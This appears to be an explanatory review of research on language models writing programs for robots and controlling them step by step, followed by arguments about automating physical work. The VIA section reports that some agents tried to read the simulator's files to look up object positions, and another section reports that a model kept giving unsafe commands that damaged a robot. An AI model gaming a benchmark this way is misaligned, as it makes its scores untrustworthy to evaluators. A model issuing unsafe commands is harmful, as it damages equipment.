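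Practice hardly helped with fitting parts together, which succeeded once in 100 attempts. All the tests were in simulation. Elmaaroufi and colleagues expect the software to work on real robots after some adjustment, but they haven't tested this.

Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *SimEX*, did test their method on a real robot with two arms and three cameras. They gave the coding agent, Claude Fable 5.1, much less to start with. The robot's interface supplied camera images, joint positions and a way to check whether an arm could reach a point. It accepted commands to move the arms and grippers but had no functions for finding or picking up an object, so the agent had to write its own.

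The agent worked in two stages. It first built a rough simulation of the workspace from a photograph and a description, using a library of ready-made shapes. In the simulation, it set itself tasks, looked for weaknesses, and improved both its functions and a written guide to what they could and couldn't do. Then it had five attempts at each task on the real robot, which took about ten minutes in total. After each attempt, it adjusted the simulation until the same failure appeared there, tested several repairs and chose one for the next attempt.

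In the final tests, the robot put four plates into a box in all 10 attempts. It folded a towel in half in 8 of 10 attempts, and scanned and packed two objects in 8 of 10. Programs that the same model wrote directly from the instructions failed all 30 times, and the best of the other methods succeeded 3 times.

Hu and colleagues explain that direct programs fail because they depend on facts that the model couldn't have learned in training and that its instructions don't mention, so it has to guess them. Examples are the exact error in a camera's position and which grips the arm can reach. A program can include this information once a person or the agent itself has measured it.

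Simulation alone wasn't enough either. In a related test with two different simulators, where one stood in for the real world, the agent's functions almost never worked at first but improved sharply after one attempt and one repair. Success on the scanning tasks in this test also depended on the model, with a rate of 67 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 82 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

These results weaken the objection that code as policy only works because people have written the important functions. The agent wrote the functions for seeing and handling objects, whereas engineers had supplied such functions in 2022. People still supplied the basic controls, the set of shapes and the simulation software, and they put the plates back on the table after each attempt. Hu and colleagues tried only one type of robot, so it is unclear how much work another type would need.

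### Programs that leave decisions to the model

A program written in advance has to anticipate everything that might go wrong. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, tested whether it is better to let a model decide what to do during the task. In their system, a programming agent writes tools that each carry out a complete movement, such as picking something up and putting it down elsewhere. A second model chooses a tool, looks at the result and chooses the next.

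Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra attempted five simulated tasks in two ways, using the same tools. When they wrote a program in advance, they succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts. When they chose each tool after seeing the result of the last one, they succeeded in 28 of 50. The models could accept images as well as text and had inspected the scene before writing their programs, so the difference came mainly from being able to react to each result.

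Ge and colleagues also report that four models had a success rate of 53 per cent with the tools and 18 per cent when they specified each movement themselves. Much of this gap comes from a task that involved swapping blocks, for which the tools included a special procedure for placing a block on a pad. The models succeeded at this task 19 times out of 20 with the tools and never without them. On the other four tasks, the success rate was 42.5 per cent with the tools and 22.5 per cent without them.

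In folding clothes, the remaining difficulty was choosing where to pinch the cloth. The programming agent revised a tool for moving objects seven times, with one of the researchers guiding it in ordinary language, until the tool could handle cloth. The four models then folded a simulated shirt in only 5 of 40 attempts. A person using the same tool, by clicking on the places to pinch and release, succeeded in 4 of 5, which shows that the tool could fold a shirt. The models often chose the very tip of a sleeve, where the fingers closed on nothing.

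Results on a real two-armed robot were better. With GPT-6 Astra choosing the tools, the robot served hot dogs in 10 out of 10 attempts, folded clothes in 8 and tossed blocks into a bowl in 7. The samples are small, and the reported costs exclude the time people spent guiding the programming agent.

### Instructions for a robot

People can also pass their knowledge to a model as ordinary written instructions. Talwar and colleagues wrote six documents for Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on a single workstation. Each document explained one step with one object, such as stacking a small blue cup on a larger one. It gave the procedure, the measurements behind it, how to repeat those measurements, and the mistakes to avoid, including checks that had wrongly suggested success.

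The model then had to do related tasks with different toys. It received pictures from a camera on the robot's wrist, so its input wasn't limited to text, and it acted by writing programs or calling nine basic operations. It completed 30 of 45 attempts without any help:

| Game | Successful attempts | Typical time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking or sorting cups | 20 of 25 | 4 to 14 minutes |
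| Putting blocks into a shape sorter | 7 of 15 | 29 to 43 minutes |
| Stacking five rings on a rod | 3 of 5 | 30 minutes |

In one failed attempt, the model mistook the sorter's rectangular hole for the square one. It measured the clearance around the block in nine different ways but never checked whether it had the right hole. It pushed harder and harder until the arm's safety system stopped it. In other failures, the model didn't account for the robot's own body. When it turned the gripper, it kept the fingertips inside the permitted area but let the rest swing towards the arm or the table.

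Talwar and colleagues also asked the model to repeat 17 successful attempts with the objects in new places. The model took about half as long because it still had its earlier measurements and programs. A new session would lose this improvement unless somebody saved the notes. The experiment didn't include attempts without the documents, so it can't show how much the instructions helped.

### The robot dog and the beach ball

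In the first phase of Project Fetch in 2025, two teams of people tried to program a robot dog, one with Claude's help and one without. Anthropic repeated most of the tasks in June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 working on its own. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved Claude's commands, but gave no other help.

| | Time for the four tasks both teams had completed | Lines of code written in total |
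|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |
| Team with Claude, 2025 | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Team without Claude, 2025 | 361 minutes | 1,136 |

The team with Claude had also completed a fifth task, and Opus 4.7 did all five in about 12 minutes: connecting to the camera, connecting to the lidar, writing a steering program, tracking the robot's position and detecting the ball. The people in the original experiment weren't roboticists, so the result doesn't mean that Claude is 19 times as fast as an expert. The comparison with earlier models is more informative. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 on the tasks alone, before the 2025 experiment, the model got stuck on connecting to the robot. Anthropic says it made no special effort to improve Claude's robotics in between.

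Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball, and the robot knocked the ball towards the starting point but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. The human teams' programs had failed in the same way, although people could nudge the ball back when they steered the robot by hand.

Connecting to a sensor suits a language model well. The manuals, the sample code and the robot's output are all text. A failed attempt usually produces an error message straight away and leaves the robot unchanged, so the model can try again under the same conditions. Success is also easy to detect, because the picture either arrives or doesn't.

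Pushing a ball offers none of these advantages. Suppose the robot's nose touches a 40 cm beach ball one centimetre to the side of its centre. Ignoring friction, the ball sets off about three degrees from the intended line and is 25 cm off course after five metres. An uneven floor or a slightly soft ball adds to the error. The robot has to detect the drift, work out how it relates to the last push and adjust the next one, all while the ball is moving. No manual describes how this ball rolls on this floor, and a bad push doesn't produce an error message.

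A person steering a robot by hand learns things like how hard to push the ball and how often to check it after a few bad pushes. A model that writes a program has to put those corrections into the program beforehand. One Anthropic researcher, who had more robotics experience than the original volunteers, wrote a program that fetched the ball without human control. That program was also text, so being limited to text can't explain why Claude failed. Anthropic thinks it very likely that current models could write a working program with more time and better supporting software.

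The argument applies only to skills that somebody can express in a program for the robot being used. The robot dog came with software that kept it balanced and moved its legs, and none of the tasks required Claude to replace it. A model can help produce that kind of skill through text by writing a reward function, as GPT-4 did in Eureka, but the policy must then be trained, and a policy trained in simulation may fail on a real floor. There is also a gap in the evidence about touch. The real robot that Ge and colleagues used could control where its hands went but not how hard they pressed, so its success with hot dogs is weak evidence about jobs that depend on force, such as tightening a screw without splitting the wood.

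## Controlling a robot step by step

Claude's program lost control of the beach ball partly because Claude had to write every correction in advance. A language model can instead work in a closed loop, writing each command while the robot moves. It can then respond to a bad push, but the robot has to wait for each command.

### Walking by numbers

Some of the earliest experiments of this kind used models that couldn't receive pictures. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023) treated movement as a list of numbers to continue. A person guided a robot's arm through a table-sweeping motion for 20 to 30 seconds, while software recorded the position and rotation of its hand about three times a second, each time as seven whole numbers from 0 to 100. The models received the first two-thirds of the list and wrote the rest without being told what the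 numbers meant. Larger models generally came closer to the person's movement. In a similar test, text-davinci-003, a text-only successor to GPT-3, received the coordinates of two loops on a whiteboard and wrote the coordinates of a third.

These were open-loop tests, because the model wrote the rest of the movement without receiving any new readings. In a closed-loop test, the model had to keep a pole upright on a simulated cart. It received the pole's angle and speed as numbers and answered 1 to push left or 2 to push right. The prompt listed earlier attempts with their scores, followed by a higher target score. Starting from 100 random attempts, text-davinci-003 worked out how to keep the pole up by moving the cart back and forth.

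The model did not need information about tables or poles for this, because it had learned from text how to continue a pattern, and a sweeping motion is a pattern. Mirchandani and colleagues considered the method too unpredictable to use outside a controlled laboratory, and too slow and expensive for most real robots.

In *Prompt a Robot to Walk with Large Language Models* (2023), Wang, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 move the legs of a simulated four-legged robot. Ten times per simulated second, GPT-4 received 33 sensor readings and replied with 12 numbers, one target position for each joint. An ordinary controller, running 200 times a second, then moved the joints towards their targets. GPT-4 had presumably learned from images as well as text, but here its input and output were only text.

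The robot walked, and on uneven ground it recovered after almost falling over. However, GPT-4 had a lot of help. The researchers first trained a neural network to walk and put 50 steps of its sensor readings and commands into the prompt. GPT-4's own commands gradually replaced these, and its leg movements ended up noticeably different from the network's, so it wasn't simply copying the network. The prompt also had to explain the task and the numbers in words, or the robot almost always fell. In one comparison, the robot completed 60 per cent of its walks when the readings were whole numbers and none when they were the original decimals, probably because GPT-4 reads a small whole number as one token but splits a decimal into several.

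Ten seconds of walking took 100 requests of about 7,300 tokens each, or about 730,000 tokens in total. GPT-4 couldn't answer ten times a second, so the simulation paused after every command until the next one arrived, which a real robot can't do in mid-stride.

### From joint forces to a joystick

The models of 2026 can receive images but still write their commands as text. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) contrasts this with specialised robot models, which need extra components to produce movements. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman and colleagues tested twelve general-purpose models, including several generations of Claude, and varied how much of the work other software did.

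The first tests were simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pendulum. One was a game similar to pinball, in which the model used flippers to keep a ball in the air. The game was new, so it could not have been in any model's training data, and all the models played it badly when they had to choose each flipper movement. Newer models did better than older ones on most of the other simple tasks. Their first attempts were usually about as poor, but they improved more after a failure.

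Robots with legs or arms were much harder to control:

| Robot | What the model wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot dog, 12 joints | Each low-level joint command | Claude Opus 4.6 kept it balanced but couldn't make it stand up |
| Robot dog | A program that controlled the joints | Several newer models balanced it for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered stable |
| Humanoid, 29 joints | Joint commands, a program or a training set-up for a new policy | No model ever made it stand up |
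| Arm | Seven numbers for each movement of the hand | 0 to 5.5% of tasks completed |
| Arm with a vision-language-action model | Changes to the movements that the other model proposed | Much better than without the other model, but worse than the other model alone |
| Robot dog with a ready-made walking policy | Speeds and turns, as with a joystick | At best 54 points out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks |

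The arm's tasks came from LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Each model had 200 attempts. The best, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 11 times, and several models never succeeded. Newer models were more likely to reach and touch the right object, but they seldom picked it up.

Success rose sharply when MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, proposed each movement and the language model could accept, change or replace it. MolmoAct alone still did better than the two together. Mythos Preview rejected too many good proposals and did worse than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, Mythos Preview's corrections made a significant share of attempts succeed.

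When the walking policy controlled the legs, most of the remaining mistakes were about where things were. On a real robot dog, Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target, a table, in the reflection on a glass door and headed for the door. Opus 4.6 treated a small bin as out of the way because it appeared left of a mark in the centre of the picture, and the robot walked into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. No model steered the robot through a full lap of the office corridors.

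### Pictures, numbers and descriptions

Berman and colleagues then tried to find out what information the models lacked. The most useful aid for the arm was a small red X that the model could move over the picture from the gripper's camera. The software reported which object was under the X and how far away it was. With this cursor, Mythos Preview's successes on ten of the tasks rose from 3 to 16 out of 50 attempts. A coloured map showing the distance of everything in the picture made almost no difference. For the robot dog, the best aid overall was a compass reading supplied as text.

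The cursor and the compass each gave the model one relevant fact in a few characters. The distance map contained more information, but the model had to extract it from the picture. Fu and colleagues had found something similar with robot programs, where most models worked better from a written description of what had changed than from the picture.

In another test, the model controlling the robot received descriptions of the scene instead of pictures. Gemini 3.1, the best of the tested models at answering questions about images, wrote the descriptions. Older Claude models made more progress with the descriptions than with the pictures. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 made slightly less, and Gemini's performance dropped more than theirs.

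The older models improved because Gemini was better than they were at extracting information from the pictures, not because words contain more than pictures. The newer Claude models could extract more for themselves, so they lost something when they had only the description.

This is a fairly encouraging result for systems that can receive only text, since a capable describer made up for most of the missing vision. But the test measured average progress, not completed tasks. A description may be exact enough to bring the gripper near a plate but not exact enough to show where the fingers should close.

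### Two hundred times too slow

To balance a legged robot by controlling its joints directly, a model would have to send about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the models that Berman and colleagues tested produced between 0.2 and 0.4 commands a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The gap is therefore:

83 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 208 and 83 ÷ 0.2 = 415

The models were 208 to 415 times too slow. Even if their speed doubled eight times, making them 256 times as fast, only the quickest would keep up.

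If a humanoid robot is treated as a pole with all its weight 70 cm above the ground, a one-degree lean will grow to about 30 degrees in 1.1 seconds unless something corrects it. The robot would already be on the floor when the model's first correction arrived.

The researchers avoided this problem by pausing the simulator while the model prepared its next command. Their results for legged robots therefore show what the models might do if they were hundreds of times faster. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should always report whether a simulator pauses, because a success rate alone can hide that the model would have decided too late.

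Delays of several seconds rule out any task in which the model itself has to react quickly, such as balancing on two legs, catching a ball, making an emergency stop or saving an object that has begun to slip. An object dropped from one metre reaches the floor in 0.45 seconds. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) measured how long models took to handle instructions for a humanoid robot. The median was between 4.4 and 5.9 seconds for three models running in the cloud and about 1.3 seconds for a small model on a local computer. Even the local model would be about 100 times too slow to control the robot's legs. The study concludes that simpler software on the robot itself should handle anything where timing is critical to safety.

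The gap shrinks if faster software does part of the work. Wang and colleagues needed only ten commands a second from GPT-4 because a separate controller moved the joints towards their targets. A model that produces 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second would still be 25 to 50 times too slow. If a walking policy handles all the leg movement, the model only has to choose a direction occasionally.

Many useful tasks don't require quick reactions. A plate on a counter will still be there in a minute, so the model has time to reason, even though reasoning makes the delay much longer. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per command at a high reasoning setting.

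Text from a slow model can also contribute to quick movement by helping to train a faster model. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), a frontier model controlled a robot to create demonstrations, which the researchers used to train a smaller policy that runs locally. Across four tasks, policies trained on a mixture of human and generated demonstrations performed as well overall as policies trained on the same total number of human demonstrations.

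### A gripper that moves only on screen

When the objects stay still, a model can use the extra time to check a movement before the robot makes it. *VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for this, built at Stanford University, that shows the model the scene with a virtual gripper drawn into it. In the simulated tasks, the scene is a three-dimensional picture that the model can view from different angles.

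To open a drawer, for example, the agent specifies a point on the handle, and the virtual gripper jumps to a position seven centimetres short of it. The agent receives a new picture, which might show that the fingers are at the wrong angle. It writes a command to rotate the gripper, checks the next picture and continues until the position looks right. The robot's actual gripper, which is simulated in these tests, moves only when the agent sends a command to execute the plan. An ordinary controller then moves it to the chosen position, and the agent checks the result before planning the next movement.

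The agents received pictures, but their output was only text, including their mouse clicks.

The researchers tested VIA on six simulated tasks: turning on a stove, opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate, fitting a square nut over a peg, arranging seven blocks as a rainbow, and building a T from three blocks. Each model attempted each task ten times. Five of the models also attempted the tasks without the virtual gripper. They received the same kinds of pictures and readings but had to send each target position directly to the controller.

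| Model | Success without the virtual gripper | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7% | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.3% | 85.0% |

The virtual gripper greatly helped every model except GPT-6 Astra, which hardly needed it. Astra's perfect score was 60 successes in 60 attempts, which is still plausible with a true failure rate of up to about 5 per cent.

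Building the T was the hardest task for most models. All the agents worked out that they should turn the bottom block by 45 degrees to give the two upper blocks more support. But the upper blocks had to be within about eight millimetres of the right place, and only Astra could reliably put them there.

The researchers also had to stop the agents from reading the simulator's files, because some had tried to look up the exact positions of the objects. An agent that did this could score well without locating anything in the pictures.

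In a further test, people wrote out how to do five of the tasks, including example gripper positions. With these written demonstrations, success rose from 62 to 76 per cent for Opus 4.8 and from 68 to 74 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The effect varied between tasks, with Sol going from 3 to 8 successes out of 10 with the nut but from 10 to 8 with the stove. With so few attempts, some of these changes may be chance. People can evidently pass on some practical knowledge in writing, but the instructions couldn't make up for errors in judging positions.

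VIA also worked on a real robot with wheels and one arm. Using GPT-6 Astra, it succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts at five tasks, including folding a towel and pulling a lamp's chain. In the one failure, the gripper reached for the lamp's stem, which was the same silver colour as the chain. The arm blocked the camera while wiping a table, so the agent moved it aside every few strokes to check whether the mark had gone. In one attempt, the table didn't come clean while the gripper held the wipe, so the agent dropped the wipe and pushed it around with the gripper closed.

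### How 5.5 per cent and 100 per cent fit together

The success rate was at most 5.5 per cent in one study and 100 per cent in another, even though three of VIA's tasks also came from the LIBERO collection. Most of the difference comes from the models and the interface.

Without the virtual gripper, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 6.7 per cent of attempts, close to the best result that Berman and colleagues got from the slightly older models they tested. With the virtual gripper, it succeeded in 65 per cent, so a better interface can raise the success rate about tenfold. A better model can have a similar effect, since Astra reached 93.3 per cent without the virtual gripper.

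Pausing the simulator while the model answers explains very little of the results. Berman and colleagues paused it for legged robots but let it run for the arm, where waiting made little difference because the arm had a fixed base and didn't have to balance. VIA's results on a real robot, where pausing the world is impossible, also show that a model that answers slowly can still succeed when the objects stay still.

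The choice of tasks matters too. In *From Reasoning to Action*, Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026) gave newer models ten longer LIBERO tasks without a virtual gripper. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra completed 44 per cent, Gemini 4 Argon 43 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 33 per cent. Across all models and settings, about half the attempts to put two grocery items into a basket succeeded. But the models failed all 180 attempts to put two mugs on the correct plates, and all 180 attempts to put a mug on a plate and a pudding to its right. Astra's 93.3 per cent in the other study therefore doesn't show how well it would do on household tasks in general.

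The same study found that the gripper moved, on average, only 64 to 72 per cent of the distance the model had specified. A person using the arm would notice this after a few movements and compensate. The models often mentioned the shortfall in their notes after failed attempts, but Espinola and colleagues never passed those notes on to later attempts.

More reasoning helped most of these models. Astra's success rate rose from 28 per cent at the lowest setting to 44 per cent at the highest, and Opus 5.5's rose from 9 to 33 per cent. Berman and colleagues had earlier found little benefit from reasoning in most of their models. If the newer pattern holds, higher reasoning settings will tend to make a model choose movements better but more slowly, which is acceptable for handling groceries but not for balancing.

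### Real arms that sag and overheat

Simulations leave out many small faults of real machines. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, tested nine models on a real two-armed robot. For each movement, the model wrote the position, rotation and opening of one or both grippers. It could take at most 40 actions per task and received partial credit for completing some of the steps.

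The best models averaged 45 to 48 per cent, mostly from partly finished tasks, though the five strongest stacked bowls in at least 70 per cent of attempts. No model stood two bottles upright, partly because the bottles were so far away that the arms were almost fully stretched. GPT-6 Astra graded every attempt, including its own, from video, so its judgement could have affected the scores.

Picking up a bowl shows how a model can partly make up for the lack of touch. The bowls were too wide for the gripper, so it had to pinch the thin side wall. The gripper's sensor then gave almost the same reading as when the fingers closed on nothing. The stronger models lifted the gripper to see whether the bowl came with it. The weaker ones often misread the sensor, let go of a bowl they were already holding and tried again.

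Slow thinking also caused a physical problem. Gemini 4 Argon, which had the highest score, sometimes left the arms stretched out for so long between commands that a motor overheated and ended the attempt.

The best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, though a score of 48 per cent can double only once more. The highest speed rose from 12 to 54 completed steps an hour, where a step might be putting one object into a safe. That is still more than a minute per step, and the fastest setting cost $4.51 per step. The cheapest model cost $0.38 per step but took about four minutes for each.

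Leet and colleagues describe tests by another team in which GPT-6 Astra outperformed all 40 published robot policies on a set of simulated tasks. But the team stopped testing it on real arms after 33 recorded attempts because Astra kept giving unsafe commands, which damaged the hardware.

### A puppeteer in the cloud

In the essay *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola generalizes from early results like these and compares a language model to a puppeteer that can pick up any robot body. Most robots today run onboard software that engineers have adapted to one type of machine, so each new kind of robot takes considerable work. A model in the cloud isn't adapted to any particular robot, so Isola expects the ability to control robots to spread easily to existing machines.

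Researchers had doubted that language models could control robots step by step because the models were too slow, had poor spatial skills and didn't understand physical causes well enough. Isola thinks newer models are starting to overcome these limitations. The essay's main prediction is about how widely this kind of control will spread, not how skilled any one robot will be. Isola accepts that robots controlled by language models are still far less capable than those with dedicated systems.

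There is now some evidence that general-purpose models can compete with dedicated systems on certain tasks. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), an agent using GPT-6 Astra completed 73.2 per cent of short tasks, more than any of the robot-trained policies in the comparison. It had no robot training, but it received a written description of one example of each task. VIA also supports this, because Astra ran two very different robots without extra training.

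Connecting a model to a new robot still takes some work. For the real robot, the VIA researchers wrote different tools and instructions and measured how far each wrist joint could turn. This is much less work than training a new policy, but more than just giving the model access to the motors. Whether a test should credit the model for what the robot's own controller does is a separate question.

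Isola lists lower reliability and the delay between commands as remaining limitations, but expects researchers to overcome them. Isola also warns that hackers could exploit the connection between the model and the robot.

The delay is a bigger obstacle for some machines than the essay suggests. Isola writes that a car might be as easy to control as a factory arm. At 50 km/h, a car travels 35 to 69 metres in the 2.5 to 5 seconds a model takes to produce one command. The model could choose the destination, but the car would need its own software to steer and brake.

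## Does automating thought lead to automating physical work?

Engineers work mostly at computers to write and improve the software that steers a car or balances a robot. An AI system that could do every desk job could presumably do this work too, even if it emitted only text. Several forecasters therefore expect robots to take over physical work soon after AI takes over mental work. If they are right, a date for AGI that excludes physical tasks will precede the automation of physical work by only a few years.

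### The argument and the people who make it

The reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system that can do all desk-based research can do the desk-based part of robotics research.
2. A lack of such research is the main thing holding robots back.
3. Robot bodies that already exist, or that companies could soon build, are good enough for most physical jobs.
4. Robots that can do those jobs can also work in the factories that make robots, so their number can grow quickly.
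5. AI will therefore automate most physical work within a few years of automating desk work.

The software engineer Steve Newman relied on this conclusion when discussing how to define AGI. He expected highly capable robots to arrive at most a few years after AI could handle most knowledge work. Asked for reasons, he cited fast progress in robot software, the help AI would give to robotics research, and the heavy investment that would follow once general-purpose robots seemed within reach. He called this handwaving and admitted that he knew little about progress in hardware.

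Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed case in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder thinks that an AI able to do every remote job could operate robots itself, much as a person does by remote control, without first having to invent a separate system to control them. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also expect automated thinking to lead to automated factories, but after a stage in which AI directs human workers.

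### What counts as desk work

The premise about research is almost true by definition, and there is already some evidence for it. Claude connected to a robot dog's sensors and, within minutes, programmed it to detect a ball, and coding agents have improved robot software by practising in simulation. A model limited to text output can still produce code, designs and analyses, since all of these can be written as text. But robotics research also involves building prototypes, breaking them and finding out why they broke, and the premise doesn't cover this work.

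Binder's shortcut needs a stronger assumption, that AI can do all remote work. He argues that remote work includes jobs as varied as mechanical engineering and animation, so a system able to do all of it must have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and learning on the job. Such a system would have what it needs to run machines.

Today's models have some of these abilities without the others. Models that write excellent software have proposed drilling a brass part in the wrong place, and they take seconds to choose a single movement. These failures are consistent with Binder's argument, since he says that current systems are not close to AGI. But his conclusion applies only to a system that can do every remote job, so a forecaster who declares AGI based on essays, exams and code can't rely on it.

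### The 100,000-year data gap

Language models learned from writing that already existed. Robots have no comparable source of data, according to the roboticist Ken Goldberg in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). He estimates that a person would need around 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model that accepts both. To learn movement in the same way, a robot needs video paired with the motor commands that produced each motion. The largest collection of such data reported by August 2025 held about one year's worth. At that rate, building a robot data set as large as a chatbot's would take 100,000 years.

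Goldberg goes through the ways of collecting data faster. They differ in how much a brilliant researcher who never left the desk could do about them:

| Source of data | Goldberg's objection | What desk work could improve |
|---|---|---|
| People steering robots by remote control | Someone has to choose every motion, over and over | Learning methods that need fewer demonstrations |
| Simulation | Tiny errors in contact and friction ruin the result | The physics software, but not the measurements it needs |
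| Internet videos | Exact finger movements are hard to recover from flat pictures | The software that recovers them, though the pictures don't record force |
| Robots already at work | Most repeat one task, and companies save little of the data | Very little until somebody deploys more varied robots |

Simulation is the most promising of these for the argument, because writing a better simulator takes mainly programming and physics. It already works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. Handling objects is harder to simulate because it depends on slight bending and on friction, which varies with microscopic differences between surfaces. Goldberg says an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A real robot can supply some of the missing measurements, as one did for the agent that learned to fold towels, but collecting them takes physical work.

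Goldberg proposes giving robots narrow jobs and collecting data while they work. His company, Ambi Robotics, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. Its robots combine learned skills with conventional engineering, and people help when a machine drops something. Goldberg therefore has a commercial interest in this approach. He accepts that methods based purely on learning will eventually prevail, but he disputes the timing. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang expect humanoid robots to do surgery or replace factory workers within a few years.

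The figure of 100,000 years assumes a tiny fleet, and a larger one would collect the data much sooner. If 40,000 robots each recorded eight hours of varied work a day, they would collect 100,000 years of data in about seven and a half years. A million robots would need less than four months. But it is difficult to get a million robots to do varied work, because either they must already be useful or a great many people must steer them.

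The figure also holds only if robots have to learn the way chatbots did. People learn to stack boxes without thousands of years of practice, so much more efficient learning is possible, and working out how could be largely desk research. Since Goldberg wrote, general-purpose models with no robot training have beaten robot-trained policies on some short tasks. This suggests that knowledge from text and images can replace part of the missing data, at least for jobs that don't depend on force.

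### Lighting a match with numb fingers

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, centred his argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) on force and touch. He describes a laboratory video in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When she tries again with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

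A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Companies such as Tesla and Figure have tried to teach robots mainly from video of people's hands, but video records none of what those sensors detect, so more of it would not supply the missing data.

Brooks discusses an obvious counterexample, language models, which became fluent without the experience of the world that many researchers had thought necessary. He explains that people had already worked out much of how to record and transmit language. Writing stores language for distant readers, and telephone engineers had learned which parts of a sound a listener needs to follow speech. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, send it elsewhere and play it back, so roboticists don't yet know what touch data to collect, let alone have enough of it. Brooks expects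 the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

The match experiment also supports the other side, because the woman did light the match. Binder makes a similar point about amputees, who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. An intelligent controller can evidently make up for a lot of missing sensation if it can work slowly.

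Hardware has improved as well. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a robot hand from the Singapore company Sharpa with more than 1,000 touch sensors in each fingertip, able to detect a force of 0.005 newtons, about the weight of half a gram. A human fingertip has roughly the same number of sensors. It is still unclear how to use the readings, or whether the hand would survive a year in a factory. Brooks notes that no hand with jointed fingers has yet been strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Developing better materials and longer-lasting joints would require some hands-on work in a workshop.

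### How much faster thinking would help

A formula called Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the benefit of speeding up only one part of a job. If thinking makes up a share *p* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose that developing a robot hand takes 100 weeks, 60 for thinking and 40 for building and testing. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, that part takes 6 weeks. The building and testing still take 40, so the whole project takes 46 weeks and is about 2.2 times faster.

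The result depends heavily on the share, which nobody has measured for robotics. The figures below are therefore also illustrative:

| Share of the project that is thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking takes no time | Length of a ten-year project with thinking 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times | 8.2 years |
| 40% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 6.4 years |
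| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 4.6 years |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times | 2.8 years |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times | 1.9 years |

If Brooks is right that dexterity needs at least ten more years at the normal pace, Newman's "few years at most" is possible only if most of the work in robotics is thinking. Achieving dexterity in under three years would require thinking to make up nearly 80 per cent of the work.

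The formula treats the physical part as fixed, but better thinking could shrink it. A good researcher chooses experiments that rule out more possibilities, and a laboratory can run twenty robots at once instead of one. If simulation replaced half of the 40 weeks of testing, and the simulated half ran ten times faster, the project would take 28 weeks, a speed-up of 3.6 times. The quality of simulators therefore affects both robot training and how much of the research needs a workshop. Endurance tests are harder to shorten, because finding out whether a joint lasts a year can take most of a year.

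### If people can steer robots, why do so few?

An AI that operated robots directly could avoid much of this research. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that adults can do many different tasks with a cheap, makeshift remote-controlled robot after a few hours' practice. An AI as capable as those adults should be able to do the same. This is an argument about AGI in principle, since Byrnes's definition of AGI includes learning to use unfamiliar robots quickly, and he doesn't expect today's kind of language model to meet that definition.

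One reply is that if robot bodies were good enough, businesses would already be using them. Plenty of capable people around the world would steer a robot for perhaps a dollar an hour, yet hardly anyone has such a job. On this view, the robots themselves fall short of the human body, which heals, lasts for decades with little maintenance, uses little energy and is packed with sensors.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Paying a remote operator a dollar an hour would hardly change that. Even if the robot also worked at a third of a person's speed, it would pay for itself in about 20 weeks. If robots at that price could really do the work, companies would be buying them and hiring operators by the million. Slowness alone can't explain why they aren't. The robots must be unable to do many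 of the tasks, break down too often, or need too much supervision.

Some of the trouble may lie in the connection between the operator and the robot. Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who says that operators can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists, can do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them, and have no sense of touch. Holson guesses that their movements are accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel. An AI wouldn't need a headset or hand controls, and if it ran nearby it wouldn't be delayed by a slow internet connection. It could also use every reading from the robot's sensors, but it would still lack touch data if the fingers had no touch sensors.

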